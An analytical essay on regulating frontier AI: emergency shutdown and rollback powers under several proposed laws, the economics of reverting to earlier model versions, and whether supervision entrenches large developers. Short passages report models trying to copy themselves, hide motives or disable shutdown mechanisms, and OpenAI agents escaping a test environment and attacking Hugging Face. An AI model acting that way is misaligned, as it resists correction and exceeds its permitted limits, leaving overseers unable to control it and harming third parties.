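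California's recommendations, announced on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), are intended to limit this discretion. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of a model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would stay in force during a court challenge unless a judge suspended it. CalMatters reports that the power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to act, so the company would have the first chance to contain the problem.

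None of this is law. Governor Gavin Newsom planned an executive order for December to let agencies prepare for bills that lawmakers had only just drafted, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, supports "real shutdown authority". Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, though a special session or a two-thirds vote could speed this up. He expects companies to challenge the shutdown power as a violation of due process.

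Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. According to Baker Botts, the department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

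| | Who decides | On what showing | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate; serious concern after an evaluation for measures against a risk | No set timetable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident has occurred | At once; appeals do not pause the order |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control | At once, unless a court suspends the order |
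| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk above a set level of harm, from one of three causes | When the judge rules |

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since it had to withdraw its models in June. Federal judges can act within a day or two in an emergency. But the government would need to prepare a detailed case about a model it may have known for only a few weeks, and the states would lose the ability to suspend a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim reports that Anthropic later called the draft's language on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. By November 30, Amodei was asking for the government to be able to block models that pose unacceptable risk, so the draft may no longer represent the company's position.

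California's approach seems the best of the four for emergencies, because officials can act first and a court can correct them soon afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar sequence, but officials would have to wait for an incident to happen, even if they had strong evidence that one was imminent. Acting first is easier to defend when a mistaken order does little damage, and the amount of damage depends on whether the company has another version to offer.

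### Why an earlier version makes halting cheaper

An electricity supplier cannot shut down a faulty plant without finding the power elsewhere. When the new steam generators at San Onofre leaked, the owner could not go back to the old ones because it had removed them to make room. A bank that closes on Friday cannot reopen with the deposits it held on Wednesday, which probably helps explain why supervisors hesitate to close banks.

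A model is a file, and training a new version does not destroy the old one. If the company has kept the earlier weights, it can load them onto its servers and direct requests to them, so customers still have the service without the new version's improvements. OpenAI took about a day to roll back the GPT-4o update in 2025.

This changes how much evidence should be enough to act. Let $p$ be the probability that a new version is dangerous, $H$ the harm it would do each day if it is, and $C$ the daily cost of withdrawing it. Withdrawing it is worthwhile when

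$$pH > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

Suppose the new version gives customers $100 million of value a day, the old one would give them $95 million, and the new one might cause $500 million of harm a day. A complete shutdown costs $100 million a day, so it makes sense only if the chance of harm is above 20%. A rollback costs $5 million a day, so it makes sense if the chance is above 1%. These figures are invented and assume that the old version is safe, but the two thresholds would be far apart for most updates.

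Laws should therefore require less evidence to order a rollback than to order a shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would need the same finding before ordering either one, although the Act requires any order to be proportionate and mentions a return to "an earlier version" among the measures companies might have to prepare.

A company can only restore a version if it has kept the weights, system prompt, tool permissions, safety filters and the software that runs the model in working order. Restoring old weights would not have fixed Anthropic's 2025 faults, which were in the serving software. A company also needs enough chips to run the old version for all its customers, and it must practice the switch. If a rule required companies to keep each version ready for 90 days, Anthropic would have three or four older models on standby at its recent pace of launches.

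The most recent earlier version may also be the wrong one to restore. If a dangerous ability rises from 20% to 44% in six equal steps, going back one step still leaves it at 40%. Officials should usually ask for the last version that passed a full review, which they can identify only if the company has logged its changes. An older model may contain a security hole that a later update closed, so the company may have to fix the hole before restoring the model.

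### Where withdrawal stops working

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. A company can stop offering such a model, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers, and the same is true of stolen weights. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California's report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Nearly all the useful control over open-weight models comes before release, so officials have a much stronger reason to require prior approval for them than for models that stay on the company's servers.

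A model might also resist being shut down. Semafor reports that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable a shutdown mechanism. California's panel wants companies to plan shutdowns with their cloud providers, and independent testers to check regularly that a model could not block a shutdown or move parts of itself elsewhere. Without such tests, a shutdown plan might fail when it is needed.

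A rollback can be costly when customers have built their own products on the new version. The older model may misread their instructions, lack a tool they rely on or fail at a task they have stopped doing by hand. In the example above, suppose that switching back also costs customers $45 million a day in broken software. The total daily cost becomes $50 million, and a rollback would be justified only if the danger were more than 10% likely. This cost rises as customers adapt to the new version, so it is better to catch a bad update in its first few days.

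TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the same concern about business continuity. The AI Kill Switch Act would make officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules on shutdown measures, and a company under an order would have to notify its users where practicable. The lawyer Jonathan Tam advises large customers to restrict what AI systems may do and to have a way to suspend their autonomous functions. A hospital or power company should probably also test a second model before it needs one.

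Models used only inside the company raise the opposite problem, because they are easy to withdraw but regulators may lack the legal power to require it. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market, but this power does not clearly cover a model that was never put on the market. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that make "such technology" available to others, so a company could argue that a purely internal system falls outside it. California's recommendations are broader, and include independent testing at every stage of development and shutdown plans that cover stopping training runs and disabling autonomous agents. Stopping an internal model may also not be enough if it has already written code or produced training data for its successor, because the company would have to find and check that work too.

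Finally, a halt cannot reverse what a model has already done. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible, and someone who has read a medical record cannot unread it. The remaining remedies are compensation and punishment. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that hundreds of agents escaped a testing environment, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). A judgment could make companies more careful, but at the current pace of releases, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times before a court decides the case.

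## Judging whether supervision protects the largest companies from competition

Inspectors, audits and standby versions of a model cost money. Critics expect this expense to entrench established companies, protecting them from competitors. Regulation can do this through entry permits, costs that are the same for small and large companies, an implied promise of rescue, and the influence that companies gain over the rules.

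### Four routes to entrenchment

Utility regulators limited entry on purpose. States let in only one power company because a second set of lines down the same street would add a great deal of cost without serving more homes. This reasoning is weaker where rivals don't need to duplicate a network. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, approved no new long-distance carrier in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the AI companies' proposals.

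Compliance costs that do not grow with a company's size protect the largest companies in a less visible way. Any company may compete, but each one needs a compliance department, and the smallest have the fewest sales to pay for it.

If lenders expect the government to rescue a company because its failure would hurt too many people, they will charge it less interest than a rival that could go bankrupt. Companies gain influence over the rules through their expertise and constant contact with regulators, and this influence can gradually become the regulatory capture that worries critics of resident inspectors.

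| Route | Utilities | Large banks | Defense contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry permit | Strong, usually deliberate | Charter and deposit insurance | Clearances and system authorizations |
| Costs that do not grow with size | Little effect without a local rival | Heaviest for small banks | Heaviest for small suppliers |
| Implied rescue | Commissions rarely let service lapse | Strong in the 2008 crisis | Some, for suppliers the military cannot replace |
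| Influence over the rules | Through rate cases | Through daily contact and comments on draft rules | Through technical specifications |

In 1971, Congress guaranteed $250 million in loans to keep the aircraft maker Lockheed in business. No American statute gives frontier AI developers an entry permit or a promise of rescue. Such a promise could still develop if hospitals, banks and government offices came to depend on one developer's models, and that dependence could arise without any supervision. OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might "backstop" the financing of its chips, then withdrew the remark.

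### What European privacy law did to small companies

The best evidence on costs comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It applied to companies of nearly every size, so it shows what happens when lawmakers make little allowance for small companies.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied web technology vendors, the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* they followed the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect. A week after it did, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and the concentration of the market rose by 17%. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

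$$H = \sum_i s_i^2,$$

where $s_i$ is vendor $i$'s share of all the links between websites and vendors. In an invented market with two vendors, a 17% rise is what happens when an even split becomes about 71 to 29.

Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. The paper measures which vendors websites chose, not why, but caution is a likely reason, since a website that could be liable for a vendor's mistakes has an incentive to drop an unfamiliar one. The overall effects faded within months, by the end of 2018, but lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

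The law's effect on mobile apps looks more serious. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated, using a model of supply and demand, that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps.

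Many of the departed apps may have had few users, so the fall in new apps matters more. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same research, reports that the number of new apps fell by 47% and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. If the law had discouraged only bad apps, the number of successful ones would have barely changed. Google also began to require new apps to support a recent version of Android in August 2018, which may account for part of the drop. The law did make apps less intrusive, a benefit that the estimate of consumers' losses does not count.

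Other studies find smaller effects on the industry as a whole. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews work that found a 2.1% fall in technology companies' profits. Another study in the review found that companies stored 26% less data, which raised their production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. According to the review, the most reliable finding is that costs are unevenly distributed, and it recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

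Frontier AI rules would cover a handful of developers instead of millions of businesses, so these numbers don't transfer directly. But AI customers might be as cautious as the websites were. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could prefer the one with government inspectors on site, even if the law exempted the other because it was small. An exemption saves a small company the cost of inspection but leaves it without the reassurance that inspection gives customers. Letting smaller developers volunteer for a cheaper form of inspection would reduce this problem.

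### What bank supervision did to small and large banks

Surveys of American community banks show the same pattern more directly. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in 2016 that compliance took about 9% of operating costs (excluding interest) at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and about 3% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. If every bank spent the same dollar amount on compliance, the share would have fallen at least tenfold, so part of the cost grows with size. The banks estimated these costs themselves, and the survey did not include the largest banks, which face the heaviest supervision.

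Regulation can get too much of the blame for weak competition among banks. More than 100 new American banks opened in a typical year between 1990 and 2008, but only seven opened from 2009 to 2013, as supervision tightened. Two Federal Reserve economists, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimated that at least three quarters of the drop would have happened without any new regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unprofitable. The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that the largest banks had borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones during the financial crisis, but that this advantage, which came from the expectation of a rescue, had since shrunk or reversed.

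The case of GE Capital, the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric, is evidence against the idea that supervision protects the largest companies. GE Capital had relied on a federal guarantee for its debt during the 2008 financial crisis. In July 2013 a council of American regulators designated it systemically important, which put it under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards. General Electric announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of the business. GE Capital's assets fell from $549 billion at the end of 2012 to $265 billion in early 2016, and the council removed the designation that June. If the designation had been a valuable promise of rescue, General Electric would have had a reason to keep it.

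General Electric had other reasons to sell its lending business, including that investors valued its factories more highly. JPMorgan Chase, whose whole business is banking, faced similar supervision and grew from about $2.4 trillion in assets in 2013 to about $4 trillion in 2024. Supervision that increases with size seems to discourage companies that can do without the supervised business. OpenAI and Anthropic could not give up frontier models, just as JPMorgan could not give up banking.

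### What a fixed cost would mean for an AI developer

Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule costs every frontier developer $20 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on the rule, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. More generally, if compliance costs a fixed amount $F$ plus a fraction $v$ of revenue $R$, the share of revenue it takes is

$$\frac{F + vR}{R} = \frac{F}{R} + v.$$

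Only the first term favors large companies. A government can reduce it by funding inspections with a levy proportional to revenue, much as American bank supervisors charge larger banks higher fees. A levy of 0.1% would take $500,000 from the small company and $50 million from the large one. The levy would not pay for the time a company's own engineers spend answering questions, and a small company has fewer engineers to spare.

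Published estimates are a poor guide to what compliance costs frontier developers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. The 17% is an upper limit for a company that starts with none of the required practices in place. Both figures come from work on the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, not on the duties of frontier developers.

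The two estimates differ widely when applied to a frontier model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at about $100 million. €400,000 is about half a percent of that, while 17% would be $17 million. The cost of frontier rules will depend mostly on how many expert staff they require, which neither estimate covers.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that developers will have to automate compliance because people cannot check systems that change so fast. Automation might make each update cheaper to check, but the software is expensive to write and cheap to reuse, which again favors the company with the most updates. If a public body wrote the software and gave it to every developer, much of that advantage would disappear.

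Delay may cost a small developer more than paperwork does. A startup that spends $1 billion a year and has no model on sale yet would spend about $164 million during a 60-day review, the longest period in the American AI Security Act. Some of that spending would still be useful, since its staff could work on the next model, but the startup would have to raise more from investors before its first sale. An established company would keep selling its existing models during the review. If a review delays launches, an estimate of compliance spending may therefore leave out the fixed cost that matters most to a newcomer.

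### What size thresholds do

Lawmakers usually try to spare small companies by setting a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful one as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, has three levels, each of which adds duties to the one below:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to, must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents.
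- A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. It qualifies if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.
- A very large developer must also accept continuing assessment by a licensed private organization. The corresponding amounts are $5 billion and $10 billion.

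*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes co-sponsor Rep. Scott Franklin as saying that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. That is true of the highest level, but a well-funded startup could reach the middle level, which begins at an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in development spending a year. For a company at that threshold, the hypothetical $20 million cost would exceed its revenue but be only 6% of its development spending. Its actual duties might cost much less, since it would need a yearly auditor and not a resident team.

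The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill uses a different rule. Besides models above 10^25 operations, Anthropic (2026) requires a company to meet only one of two financial tests, $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year. Requiring either test rather than both changes which companies count as small. The table applies both rules to four invented developers, assuming that each has trained a model above 10^26 operations and that its figures have stayed the same for three years.

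| Yearly revenue | Yearly AI development spending | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | Basic duties only | Covered |
| $300 million | $400 million | Large | Not covered |
| $1 billion | $4 billion | Large | Covered |
| $50 billion | $30 billion | Very large | Covered |

The first row is the most troubling because a laboratory that trains powerful models for its own research and sells nothing would avoid the bill's audits however much it spent. For a danger such as stolen weights, spending is a better test than sales. Anthropic's framework would cover this laboratory but place no duties on the company in the second row, which competes with Anthropic for customers. That is evidence against reading the framework as simply an attempt to burden smaller rivals. An earlier Anthropic proposal set the revenue threshold at about $100 million,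 according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, so the company has since raised it, which favors smaller companies.

Companies near a regulatory threshold may limit their growth to stay under it. In France, where extra legal duties begin at 50 employees, economists have found an unusual number of firms just below that size. If crossing a threshold costs $F$ a year and each extra dollar of revenue brings a profit of $m$, crossing is worthwhile only if it adds more than $F/m$ in revenue. If $F$ is $20 million and $m$ is 20 cents, that is $100 million, so with a threshold of $500 million, a company that expected to settle at $550 million would do better to stop just below the threshold. But a company whose revenue doubles every year grows from $500 million to $600 million in about three months, so it would gain almost nothing by waiting. Bunching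 below the threshold is therefore a smaller concern for frontier AI than for restaurants or factories.

Companies are more likely to use clever accounting. *Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and argues that high costs and heavy fines together encourage companies to obey the letter of the EU's rules while escaping as many of them as possible. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could dispute whether a new data center counts as AI development, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which takes far less computing power. The bill adds further training to the total for the original run, so developers can't escape by splitting the work into stages. Its definition of an affiliate, however, mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally it might not cover a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.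 This is probably a drafting mistake, but a company's lawyers would notice it.

A small developer nearing the threshold for supervision could also sell itself to a company already above it, since the extra duties would cost that company very little. Competition authorities might want to look closely at such a sale.

The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, and requires them to consider an increase at least every two years. This prevents a problem described in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), in which cheaper computing brings ordinary companies that can't afford to comply over a fixed threshold. But Ball also estimates that any given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A dangerous capability that costs $1 billion to develop now might cost $100 million a year later, and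 officials could not lower the thresholds to cover it.

Thresholds that only rise exempt small companies from regulation even when their models have become dangerous. Anthropic's framework suggests a yearly review and, eventually, a threshold based on what models can do, which would match the danger more closely. That threshold would be harder for companies to predict, because they might not learn they were covered until they had tested a finished model. California must review its own definitions and has asked its Department of Technology to favor ones that allow early decisions and that outsiders can verify, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

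### Rules that the industry helps to write

In a September 2026 paper, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warned about capture and "regulatory moats". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the paper also criticized industry proposals for focusing on catastrophic risk, which could leave out harms to civil rights. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, thinks outside testers cannot change what companies do unless officials have other tools to support them.

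AI companies are trying to shape the rules. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. When Demis Hassabis proposed an industry body modeled on FINRA, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the idea, as Ramzanali and Lenhart note. CircleID's *Researchers warn EU AI rules are deepening reliance on Big Tech* describes a similar worry in Europe, where the companies that signed the EU's code of practice sit on a task force that helps officials apply it. Two researchers, Oleart and Flores Moleón, say this makes the companies "co-stewards" of the rules.

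Critics of this influence disagree about what it will produce. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, fears rules heavy enough to keep rivals out. According to Townhall, he told AI companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to give way "so you can form a cartel". Michael Hiltzik, a Los Angeles Times columnist, fears oversight that is too weak. In *Of course the government should regulate AI*, he compares the AI companies to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive, who asked Congress in 2022 to put his industry under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Hiltzik says Bankman-Fried wanted that agency because it was underfunded, while the alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was aggressive.

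Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, sees the same danger. In an opinion article in the autumn of 2026, she argued that Meta's earlier attempts at self-governance had seemed designed to prevent government scrutiny. She wants enforcers to use existing product liability and consumer protection law immediately, and Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. Khan therefore treats strong supervision and strong competition as compatible, as do Ramzanali and Lenhart, who propose a new agency responsible for both safety testing and market competition.

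The evidence so far fits Hiltzik's and Khan's fear better than Sacks's. Anthropic's draft bill would set a very high bar for blocking a model, which mostly limits officials' power over Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Ball, who dislikes the idea of a central regulator, also observes that in recent decades large technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. Lawmakers who look only for such barriers could miss that a company can also benefit from using its influence to get weak rules for everyone.

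The argument that supervision protects the largest companies from competition is strongest against licenses. In 2023, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing AI models was neither feasible nor effective. Because training gets cheaper, they argued, a license would not stop determined bad actors for long, but it would stop honest newcomers and concentrate the market. They added that if thousands of products relied on a few approved models, a single flaw could affect all of them. This is a serious objection to a license that every developer needs. It is weaker against supervision of companies that have already spent $10 billion, although cheaper training also makes a spending threshold less effective.

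### Competing private overseers

Ball proposes ending the government's monopoly on regulation. The government would authorize private organizations to certify frontier developers that chose to join. It could authorize any number of these organizations, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. In return for joining, a developer would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misused its models.

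Ball gives several reasons for avoiding a single government regulator. Officials who know less than the companies tend to defer to them. Lawyers, doctors or universities threatened by AI might also lobby a single office to slow the technology down or to require a licensed professional to review its work. And Congress might not fund the office adequately. His example is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips with inadequate funding despite support from both parties.

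His scheme has no entry permit, and competition between overseers should keep their prices down. Its weak point is that it rewards certified companies with protection from lawsuits. A small developer that could not afford certification would lack that protection while its certified rivals had it, so joining might not feel very voluntary. Liability also has an advantage over audits, as the Townhall column points out, because its cost grows with what a product does. Replacing part of it with a fixed-cost certificate would probably help the largest companies most.

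Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, so that developers can't choose the most lenient overseer. That would remove much of the competition that Ball relies on. The FRONTIER Act instead penalizes leniency by revoking a private organization's license if a model it verified turns out not to meet the safety standard, unless the organization had reported the fault and the developer ignored its advice. This should help with failures that come to light quickly, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless overseer could collect fees for years before one exposed it.

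Ball later joined Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, in proposing mandatory outside audits. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a fiercely partisan commentary, called their plan "a textbook regulatory moat" and noted that one of the two was working for Anthropic. That conflict of interest is relevant, but whether audits would exclude anyone depends on their price and on which companies must have them.

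### Whether computing costs already limit the field

Supporters of supervision reply that the cost of computing power already keeps most companies out of frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the cost of the final training run as $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. It also cites a prediction of about $1 billion for models trained in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion for the next generation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted fewer than ten developers worldwide with a model trained on more than $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A company that can raise $1 billion for one training run can also raise $20 million for inspectors, which would add 2% to the cost of the run.

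This is a good answer to worries about the price of audits at the frontier, but it does not cover delay, which hurts a newcomer more than an incumbent however rich the newcomer's investors are. It also leaves out competition from cheaper models that trail by a few months, which limits what the leaders can charge. Many of these models have published weights. Townhall's column puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones and argues that an approval process would preserve that gap.

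The conflict between safety and competition is hardest to avoid with open-weight models. Prior approval makes most sense for these models because nobody can recall them after release, but a refusal would block a product that anyone could run without paying the leading companies. Exempting smaller companies would not help, since Meta, which has released open-weight models, is among the largest. An agency with the power to refuse approval should have to test an open model for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and compare it with what people can already download. If the new model adds little danger, blocking it would mainly protect the companies that sell closed models.
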